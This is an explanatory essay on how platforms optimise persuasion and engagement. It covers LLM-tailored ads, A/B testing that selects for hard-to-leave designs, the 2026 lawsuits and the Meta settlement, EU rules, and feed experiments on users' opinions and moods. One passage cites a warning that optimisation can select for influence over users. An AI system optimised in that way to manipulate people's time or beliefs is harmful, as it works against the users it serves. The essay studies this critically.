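A language model can write a version of an ad for every personality in seconds, a job that used to take a copywriter. Meta and Google now give advertisers tools that generate text and images for many versions of one ad. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found, in four studies with 1,788 participants, that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than messages that were not personalised. *Evaluating the persuasive influence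 of political microtargeting with large language models* compared messages that a model had tailored to a person's attributes with the most persuasive general message the same model could write, and found that the tailored messages were no more persuasive overall. Much of the advantage of personalising an ad may therefore disappear when the general version is good.

Telling people about the targeting doesn't seem to protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), people saw a pop-up warning alongside political ads tailored to their personality, but the ads kept their persuasive advantage.

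These studies measure what people say right after reading a message. Finding the version that sells best in the field is much harder. If 1 in 2,000 people who see an ad buys the product, an advertiser must show each version to about 3.2 million people to detect that one sells 10 percent more than another. No ordinary advertiser has enough sales to choose among a hundred versions. The platform can pool evidence from many campaigns, or it can choose by clicks, which are plentiful. But matching made no difference to clicks in the beauty campaign, so choosing by clicks would have missed the effect.

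### How a tiny effect can pay

Ads can be worth buying even when their effects are small, because each showing is cheap. The political ads in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues cost an average of $25.10 per thousand showings, or about 2.5 cents each. At that price, a shop that makes a $50 profit on each sale breaks even if one showing in 2,000 leads to an extra sale.

Political advertising works the same way. Allcott and colleagues estimate that $1,000 of presidential ads gained the party that bought them 14 net votes, but the figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 30. An earlier study of television ads estimated about six votes per $1,000. So the ads could have been a bargain for the campaign even if a study detects no effect on the election. At the top of the estimated range for donations, each dollar spent on ads raised more than two dollars.

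Online ads can be valuable to the buyer even when their effect is small. An 8 percent lift turns 100 customers into 108, and the extra eight can pay for the whole campaign, while almost everyone who saw the ad behaves exactly as before. People who claim that online ads control us, or that they are useless, confuse the size of the effect with its value to the buyer. Uplift models make campaigns cheaper by cutting out showings that would change nothing, without having to make any single ad more persuasive.

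The same arithmetic applies when the change in behavior harms the person. Matz and colleagues give the example of online casinos that aim ads at people with traits linked to problem gambling. If such a person loses $1,000 to the casino, the casino breaks even on ads at 2.5 cents each when one showing in 40,000 creates such a new customer. If everyone in the audience sees the ad once, this raises the share who gamble there by 0.0025 percentage points. If 0.1 percent would have gambled there without the ad, an experiment would need about 26 million people in each group to detect the increase.

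## Habit-forming design and constant experiments on users

An advertiser who withholds an ad from a random group learns how much the ad changes what people do. App developers run the same kind of experiment on their apps. They might reword a notification or make the next video start automatically, then keep whichever version people use more. A company that runs thousands of these experiments can find effective ways to influence people without a learning algorithm and without knowing why they work.

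### How A/B tests search for whatever holds people

The work goes round in a cycle:

1. A team picks a metric, such as minutes of use per day or the share of people who return the next day.
2. It gives a new version of a feature to randomly chosen users, usually for a week or two.
3. If the metric rises, everyone gets the new version.
4. The team tries its next idea, and the improved app is now the version to beat.

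The test measures the average uplift in minutes of use rather than sales, so a team that keeps every winning change is selecting for influence over how long people use the app. A change may win because it makes the app load faster or because it makes the app harder to stop using, and the metric doesn't distinguish between the two.

Most improvements are tiny, so a team needs many users to detect them. Suppose people use an app for an average of 30 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a gain of 0.5 percent, or nine seconds, takes about 1.1 million people in each group of the experiment. Few apps have that many users, but two such groups make up less than 0.1 percent of the people who use Meta's apps each day.

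Twenty changes that each raise use by 0.5 percent together raise it by about 10 percent. A hundred raise it by about 65 percent, enough to take a user from 30 minutes a day to 49. The real total would be lower because some apparent gains are due to chance. At the usual level of statistical significance, two or three of every hundred changes that have no effect will look like improvements. A company can check the true total by keeping a small group of users on the old version for several months.

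Product teams can therefore produce by hand the effect that Krueger and colleagues warned of in population-based training. They can guard against it by requiring that a second metric, such as sleep or satisfaction, not fall, but only if they measure it. In a September 2021 slide deck about autoplay, a YouTube employee asked how the company was measuring well-being and wrote that the current answer was "we're not?" Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, lists the deck among the court exhibits in its report *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026).

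Concern about a metric can also delay a change that would protect people. After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, a critical essay, quotes the plaintiffs' brief in a lawsuit against Meta. According to the brief, Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that teenagers' Instagram accounts be private by default, partly to protect them from unwanted sexual messages. Managers asked the growth team what effect this would have, heard that it would "likely smash engagement", and put it off for at least a year. Meta did eventually make teenagers' accounts private, and now cites this as a decision that could have hurt its growth.

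### Scroll, autoplay, notifications and streaks

Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the screen, so the feed never ends. The end of a page gives people a moment to decide whether to go on. A reader with a 10 percent chance of stopping after each page will see ten pages on average. If removing the break cuts that chance to 8 percent, the average rises to 12.5 pages, although the posts are no better.

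Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Schaffner and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, had some Netflix users turn autoplay off, and those users watched for less time per session. According to the Tech Oversight Project, YouTube staff concluded in slides from February 2018 that autoplay might be disrupting sleep and that limiting it at night could help people regain some of that sleep.

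Notifications reach people who have left the app. A notification may announce a message from a close friend or a post from someone the user barely knows, and often the user has to open the app to find out which. Facebook's year-long test showed that sending too many can backfire, presumably because people grow tired of them.

Snapchat's streaks count how many days in a row two friends have sent each other pictures. If either friend misses a day, the count goes back to zero, so a long streak gives both of them a reason to open the app even when they have nothing to send. Neither can quit without ending the streak for the other. The language-learning app Duolingo also counts streaks, but many of its users want help to practise every day, so for them the streak serves a goal they already had instead of creating an unwanted chore.

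### How use today raises use later

If using an app today makes a person more likely to use it tomorrow, a company gains more from a new feature than the first day's results show. Suppose someone's daily use is 42 minutes plus 0.3 times the previous day's use, so that it settles at 60 minutes. A new feature then adds 6 minutes a day directly. Use rises to 66 minutes on the first day and 67.8 on the second, and eventually settles at about 68.6, a total gain of 8.6 minutes a day.

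The same process works in reverse. If this person cut down to 30 minutes a day for a few weeks, they would spend 51 minutes on the first day back rather than 60. Economists can therefore test for habit by getting people to cut down temporarily and measuring their use afterwards.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether smartphone apps are habit-forming. They recruited American smartphone users to install an app that recorded their screen time, and paid some of them, chosen at random, to use social media and a few other apps less for a limited period. Those participants kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if the apps are habit-forming.

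Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits on their future use, and were not paid to set them. Many set limits, and their use fell substantially. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to set a limit in advance, because they could simply stop when they had had enough. The researchers also found that people did not fully foresee how much they would use the apps, and seemed to pay little attention to how today's use would affect tomorrow's.

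To estimate what share of social media use comes from self-control problems, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used the experiment's results to fit a model of a person who forms habits and is tempted to overuse the apps. They then calculated how much that person would use social media without the temptation. They estimated that the share is substantial, though well under half.

That calculation depends on the model, but the persistent drop in use was measured directly by comparing randomly assigned groups. The experiment took place in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had unusually few alternatives to their phones. It tested the apps as they were, so it can't show how much of the habit comes from streaks or autoplay and how much from having friends online.

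### What the companies' documents reveal

Thousands of young people, families and school districts in the United States are suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over designs they call addictive. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, counts more than 3,000 cases grouped together in a California state court and more than 3,000 in a federal court. Most of the companies' internal documents that are now public are exhibits from the federal cases, so lawyers chose them to support one side.

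The best-known exhibit is a chat between Meta employees on September 10, 2020. One wrote that Instagram "is a drug", and the reply included the line "We're basically pushers". The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) attributes both remarks to one researcher, but POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* attributes the second to another employee. The chat also included a claim that people used Instagram so much they could no longer feel reward, and a complaint that orders from the top were all about making people come back.

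The chat is good evidence that some employees were alarmed and believed management wanted return visits. It is very weak evidence about users' brains, because nobody in the exchange reported a measurement.

In 2019 slides titled "Creatures of Habit", Meta's researchers reported that teenagers could not switch off from Instagram even when they wanted to. The teenagers talked much as addicts do, describing a compulsive habit they knew was bad for them but felt powerless to resist. Like the limits people set in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, this suggests a gap between what people do and what they want to do. The finding doesn't show how many teenagers felt this way.

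The Markup reports that, according to the plaintiffs, an internal Meta study found that 55 percent of Facebook users had "mild" problematic use and 3.1 percent had "severe" problems. Meta published only the 3.1 percent, as an upper bound on problematic use. Previn Warren, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, called that a lie. Whether it was a lie depends on whether the mild cases count as problematic, which is partly a matter of definition. But readers of the published figure could not have known about the mild category, which was almost eighteen times as large.

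Meta also had a financial reason to recruit people young. Slides from 2018 put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old at roughly $270, and a report from the same year found that young users were more likely than others to stay long term. If past use increases later use, starting at 13 adds more advertising revenue than the extra years alone would bring in.

TikTok staff wrote in an internal strategy document from September 2021 that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that younger users have very little ability to regulate themselves. Staff also reported that the main thing putting people off TikTok was the belief that it was addictive. The company therefore had a commercial reason to offer tools for limiting use, though it could also have gained from tools that only made people worry less.

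In 2024, faulty redactions in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok let public-radio reporters read the state's account of internal company documents. According to the state, TikTok had worked out how many videos a person must watch to form a habit, and a new user could reach that number in one sitting. The state also said that such a user was likely to become addicted, but that doesn't follow from the number. People who love short videos will watch many on their first day and come back later, so the threshold can predict who will return even if watching changed nobody.

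Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* answers that the plaintiffs' lawyers picked misleading snippets out of millions of documents. Meta argues that the full exchanges show employees discussing hard problems candidly. The company adds that harming teenagers would be bad for business, because those who meet bullying or unwanted advances will leave for a competitor. That argument is fair for experiences that drive people away, but it is much weaker for compulsive use, which keeps them on the platform.

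### The verdicts of March 2026

Two juries found against Meta within two days. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in a case about child exploitation on its platforms. Tech Policy Press reported that in August a New Mexico court also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people.

The Los Angeles verdict the next day was the country's first on addictive design. A 20-year-old woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for years of mental health problems, and the jury awarded her $6 million. The jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and should have warned of the risk to young users (Claims Journal, *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2026). TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

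Meta disputed causation, pointing to records of abuse, academic struggles and psychiatric conditions, and noting that none of the plaintiff's therapists had identified social media as the cause. The jury rejected this defence. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), the trial judge let the verdict stand in June. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, and the appeal was still pending in early November.

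### The Oakland trial and the $17 billion settlement

A larger case opened in federal court in Oakland, California, on August 18. In *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, Bansal (2026) explains that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try claims that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws. All 29 also accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data. An eight-person jury would advise the judge, who would decide the case.

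She never had to, because on August 26 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories for up to $17.1 billion. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Some reports put the total at $18 billion because Texas reached a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains.

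The main terms of Meta's settlement limit when and for how long people under 18 can use Facebook and Instagram. Some terms become stricter if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent rules. The table is based on the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and, for the payments, on the New Jersey figures in a CyberInsider report.

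| Term | Meta alone | If the rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, both apps combined | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the states | At least $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the overnight block. Meta must also silence notifications to teenagers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, and hide the number of likes. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) adds that the apps must interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes in a day. Most terms last ten years, but the daily limit and overnight block initially last five.

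These rules change what Meta can gain from an A/B test. Once a teenager has used up the two hours, Meta earns nothing more that day from a feature that makes the app harder to leave. Until then, the company still gains from extra minutes. Videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the limit, so Meta also has a new reason to promote them.

Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow, and can turn off autoplay. These options will probably matter less than the defaults. MLex (2026) reported that the states presented documents in Oakland which, they argued, showed Meta knew that few teenagers used its safety tools. Meta says that 97 percent of American teenagers aged 13 to 15 have kept the default restrictions on their Instagram accounts, but these teenagers need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the figure is poor evidence that they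 are content with the restrictions.

Infinite scroll is among the design features that Meta's teen social media settlement does not address, according to the Stanford researcher Jennifer King, quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, but Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute notes that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. If so, the public may never learn whether the settlement's limits reduced compulsive use. Meta has also promised a new research foundation data from users who consent, which may help, although these volunteers may differ from other teenagers.

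### What a settlement does not prove

Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The Oakland trial ended after eight days, so the judge never ruled on whether Instagram's design had harmed anyone. The size of the payment doesn't measure any such harm either, because the states had also sued over children's data and misleading statements, and Massachusetts' share includes money for unrelated claims about Cambridge Analytica.

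The companies have since settled the next test case as well, before a jury could hear it. Jury selection for a trial of Meta and Snap began in Los Angeles on October 28, 2026, according to Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*. The two plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, said that heavy use of Snapchat and other platforms had contributed to their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube had settled weeks earlier. Meta had settled with both plaintiffs by October 30, and Snap settled on November 2.

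Courts pick such cases as bellwethers, or representative tests, to learn how juries respond and what the remaining claims are worth. One verdict is far too small a sample to estimate what the companies would owe in total, which would be $18 billion if all 3,000 cases in California's state court were worth the $6 million from the first verdict. Bansal quotes the law professor Eric Goldman as saying that settling the test cases defeats their purpose as a statistical sample. The remaining verdicts would also be a biased sample, because the companies can settle the cases they most fear losing.

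Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win. They have a decent argument that a plaintiff can rarely show that a specific feature harmed her, but it is a subtle argument to make to jurors who dislike the companies. An A/B test can show that autoplay adds an average of two minutes of use a day, but not whether one girl would have become depressed without it.

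The first federal case brought by a school district was also due to go to trial this year, but all four companies settled by May. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) expects the next trial, in a case from Tucson, Arizona, in January 2027.

### Whether liability for design threatens speech

Under Section 230, a federal law from 1996, people generally can't sue a website over what its users post. To avoid this, the plaintiffs sued over how the platforms work. Massachusetts' highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not automatically protect a company from claims about the design of its own product.

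Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), by Mike Masnick, argues that the distinction between design and content is false. Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but on which every video shows paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, the article argues, so any harm must depend on the content. Every forum, search engine and email provider has to decide how to present what other people write. Masnick warns that if each of those decisions can lead to a lawsuit, Section 230 will protect almost nothing, and small sites will be at risk along with Meta.

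The thought experiment shows that design has no effect without content, but design can still change how much people watch. If a company gives two random groups the same catalogue of videos and turns on autoplay for only one, any extra viewing in that group is an effect of autoplay, even though it would disappear if every video showed paint drying. Masnick's objection is stronger for ranking. A recommender system's design consists largely of decisions about which posts people see, and a court that penalises those decisions penalises something close to an editor's judgment. A rule against notifications at 3 a.m. is much less of a problem because it applies regardless of their content.

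Even limits that apply regardless of content can restrict speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that teenagers also use social media for research and activism, and that the settlement imposes limits on them instead of giving them tools to set their own (EFF, 2026). Adults will also have to complete age checks. Anyone who opens a new account and doesn't complete a check within 14 days gets a teenager's account, whatever age they gave. The settlement caps how often Meta may mistake a teenager for an adult, but sets no cap on the reverse error.

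EFF is also concerned that states could use the settlement to restrict what teenagers see. The settlement commits Meta to its existing rules on what is suitable for teenagers, and states can now enforce those rules. Meta has used one of them to remove information about abortion medication. An attorney general who dislikes such posts could threaten legal action to keep them from teenagers, and Meta would find it harder to defend its choices as free speech because it signed the agreement.

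### Addictive design in European law

The European Union relies on regulators rather than juries. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed option without profiling and to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to children and mental well-being. The European Commission, which enforces the law, can therefore act against a feature without proving that it injured a particular person.

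It first did so over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave people points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission opened a case in April 2024. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU, and that August the Commission made TikTok's promise not to bring it back legally binding.

In 2024 the Commission also opened broader investigations into TikTok and into Facebook and Instagram, partly over designs that may encourage addictive behaviour. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok had broken the law by failing to assess and reduce the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll, the feature that Meta's American settlement leaves in place.

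## Measured effects on users' beliefs, moods and tastes

To find out whether a feed changes its users, researchers have to measure users' opinions, moods and tastes as well as their clicks. Some have shown randomly chosen people different feeds and then surveyed them. Others have audited deployed systems from outside, using volunteers, test accounts or donated data. The results conflict. Reordering posts on X for a week changed how people felt about the opposing party, while altering Facebook feeds for three months changed none of the political attitudes that researchers measured.

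### Ratings that follow the prediction

*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested whether showing people a prediction of their taste pulls their own ratings towards it. In one laboratory experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Before watching, some read that a recommender system expected them to give it 1.5, and others read 4.5, though both numbers were made up. People who saw the low prediction gave an average rating of 2.78, compared with 3.48 for those who saw the high one and 3.22 for those who saw none. The high and low groups differed by 0.71 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a single line of text.

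When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank from 0.70 points to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, so people were not just repeating the last number they had seen. Seeing the prediction before or after the episode made no difference, so the number probably affected how people rated the episode rather than how much they enjoyed it.

Another 197 people got predictions from a working recommender, but the researchers had secretly raised or lowered the predictions by 1.5 points for some of them. Ratings were 0.52 points higher in the group with raised predictions than in the group with lowered ones. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to or taken from the prediction moved the rating by about 0.35 points.

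When displaying a predicted rating pulls users' own ratings toward it, the recommender looks more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would give a joke 3 stars and the system predicts 4. If seeing the prediction raises the person's rating to 3.35, the recorded error is 0.65 instead of 1, and the system then trains on the 3.35.

The experiments are good evidence about ratings but weaker evidence about tastes, because people rated each item once, straight after seeing it, and nobody checked whether they chose similar shows a month later. Social feeds also rarely display a predicted rating. According to a follow-up from the same research group, *Understanding effects of personalized vs aggregate ratings* (2016), a plain ranked list may reduce or remove the bias.

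### Facebook's experiments on mood and voting

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a list. In one group, each positive post from a friend had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user. Another group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had a control group that lost a similar number of posts at random.

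People who saw fewer positive posts wrote posts with 0.1 percentage points fewer positive words, or one word in a thousand, and 0.04 points more negative words. When Facebook hid negative posts instead, people used 0.07 points fewer negative words and 0.06 points more positive ones. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, which Facebook could detect only because each group contained about 155,000 people who posted that week.

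The paper calls this emotional contagion, but it measured the words people posted, not their moods. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The effect on how much people wrote was larger than the effect on tone. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 percent fewer words.

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes a Facebook experiment on voting that measured offline behavior. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, about 60 million American adults saw a message at the top of their feeds that encouraged them to vote and showed the faces of up to six friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 others saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message.

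The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The version without faces had no effect. Each close friend who had received the message also raised a person's likelihood of voting by 0.22 points. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, 280,000 of them through friends.

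These estimates are imprecise, because almost everyone got the message and the control group was small. The direct effect could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 points. Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, and *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reported a difference of 0.17 points that could have been due to chance. Adjusting for past voting raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with a range from 0.03 to 0.44.

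The two elections together are good evidence that a platform can change behaviour outside the app. The message raised turnout more than Acronym's ads did in 2020. But it encouraged voting, which most recipients already approved of, so it can't show whether a feed could change whom they vote for.

### The dispute over consent

Facebook did not ask users if they wanted to take part in these experiments. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* says the voters of 2010 joined "unwittingly". For the mood experiment, Kramer and colleagues argued that people had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Two of the three researchers had been at Cornell University, but its ethics board decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

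In July 2014 Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that researchers should normally obtain informed consent and let people opt out. American rules for research on human subjects require this in most cases, and so does the journal, but Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the rules. Verma defended the decision to publish but conceded that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

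Hiding good news could matter a great deal to a few people who are already depressed, so a tiny average effect doesn't settle whether the mood experiment was ethical. In Facebook's defence, it was already choosing which posts to hide, and it tests changes to its ranking all the time. The experiment differed from those tests mainly in that Facebook published the result. If companies are condemned for publishing such results, they have a reason to keep them secret. Later academic studies solved the problem of consent by recruiting volunteers, but people who agree to let researchers watch them may not be typical.

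### Altered feeds in the 2020 election

Meta worked with academics on several experiments around the 2020 US election. In one, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) did not change significantly.

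In a related experiment with 23,377 users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Another team removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some users in a trial of 23,000. These users saw far less political news and clicked less, but their opinions stayed the same, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

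*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, a further paper from the project by a team under Olivier Bergeron-Boutin, came out in July 2026. It examined pages, groups, accounts and websites that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. Such sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu. Nearly 80 percent of this content went to 23 percent of users. For three months, the team removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of its nearly 16,000 volunteers. Those users' exposure fell by about 70 percent, but none of ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, changed on either platform.

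Rizoiu calls the study good science but points out that it removed only about 3 of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The study also counted a source as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had caught it at least twice, so unchecked sources counted as trustworthy.

### What the emergency settings changed

Meta changed the comparison feed while the 2020 trials were running. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many of which made unreliable news less visible to everyone. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimate from separate Facebook data that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent in this period. Guess and colleagues had not reported the measures. Science, which had published their paper, later conceded in an editorial that the measures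 might have affected the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The dispute is mostly about the finding that Facebook's ranking protected people from untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of such content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed contained 10 untrustworthy posts in every 100, the ranked feed contained 5.9. Undoing the emergency measures' 24 percent cut would raise 5.9 to 7.8, still below 10, so the measures probably account for a large part of the difference but not all of it. This correction is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and the measures covered only part of the trial. A surge in false claims about the election may also have hidden some of the measures' effect.

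The measures' effect on the attitude results is harder to determine. If Facebook's usual ranking stirs up hostility by promoting provocative posts, a trial that ran while Facebook was suppressing some of those posts would underestimate the harm. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because Meta has not disclosed when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

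*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did not need the platform's permission, because X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76 percent had been using the ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on for some people and off for others.

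Switching users from a chronological feed to a ranked one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 25 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

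The accounts that people follow may explain the difference. About half the posts in each feed were political, but the ranked feed contained more posts from activists and less than half as many from news organisations. Among people new to the ranked feed, 11.7 percent followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Anyone who follows an activist keeps seeing that activist's posts after turning the ranking off. Removing the algorithm for a few weeks therefore doesn't undo what it did earlier, which could also be why Guess and colleagues found no change on Facebook.

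The study's main weakness is that participants had picked their original feed themselves. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who choose to avoid the ranked feed may react to it unusually. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly affected. The ranked feed increased both engagement and conservative opinions, but the study doesn't show that X gained engagement because opinions had changed.

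Audits of Twitter, now X, have found that its ranked feed favours the right, but they measured only what the feed showed, not how it affected users. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used as its control group nearly 2 million randomly chosen accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. It found that, even before Elon Musk bought the company, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's two feeds and found 39 percent more toxic content in the ranked one. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed left-leaning users 22 percent more right-leaning posts and right-leaning users 17 percent fewer left-leaning posts.

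### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so its effects can cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that varied exposure to only one kind of post. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts expressing at least four of these attitudes made up about a tenth of the average feed. For a week in summer 2024, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. The study was completed by 1,256 people.

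Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less sadness and 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale. These changes in mood did not show up in the survey after the experiment.

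Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Puzzlingly, cutting exposure by 91 percent changed feelings no more than raising it by 23 percent did, though this may be chance, since the margins of error were about 2 degrees. The study did not follow people afterwards to see whether the warmth lasted.

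The time people spent on X did not change significantly, and neither did their likes or reposts. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. If these results hold generally, a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. The milder changes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had a smaller effect in the same direction.

### What YouTube pushes and what viewers seek

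Someone who watches extreme videos on YouTube may have followed its recommendations or sought out the videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to distinguish these two causes.

A team led by Manoel Ribeiro traced the comments of nearly 6 million users and found that people who commented on milder fringe YouTube channels later tended to comment on more extreme ones. That pattern would appear whether YouTube or their own interests led them to the more extreme channels. Researchers can remove the effect of viewers' interests by using test accounts and choosing what each one watches. Using 100,000 such accounts, Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos, although the videos became only slightly more extreme as an account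 followed more recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave test accounts the viewing histories of real people. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, its recommendations soon became moderate too.

Browsing records can show how often real people end up in this position, which test accounts can't. In the records that Hosseinmardi and colleagues collected, viewers often reached political videos through links on other websites. Chen and colleagues found that few people watched extremist channels, and that those who did usually subscribed to them already. YouTube could still have introduced these viewers to the channels before the records began. It had also changed its recommendations in 2019, so later data may be weak evidence about the earlier system.

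Liu and colleagues tested the effect on opinions by building their own copy of YouTube's interface. In four experiments, 8,883 people watched real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, they chose each new video from four recommendations. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched, and others got three. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

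The slanted lists changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their opinions. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, the only significant shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among one group of moderates, both in the same experiment. The fourth experiment used a fixed series of increasingly extreme videos and found no substantial effect either. Single videos did persuade some people. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a liberal one.

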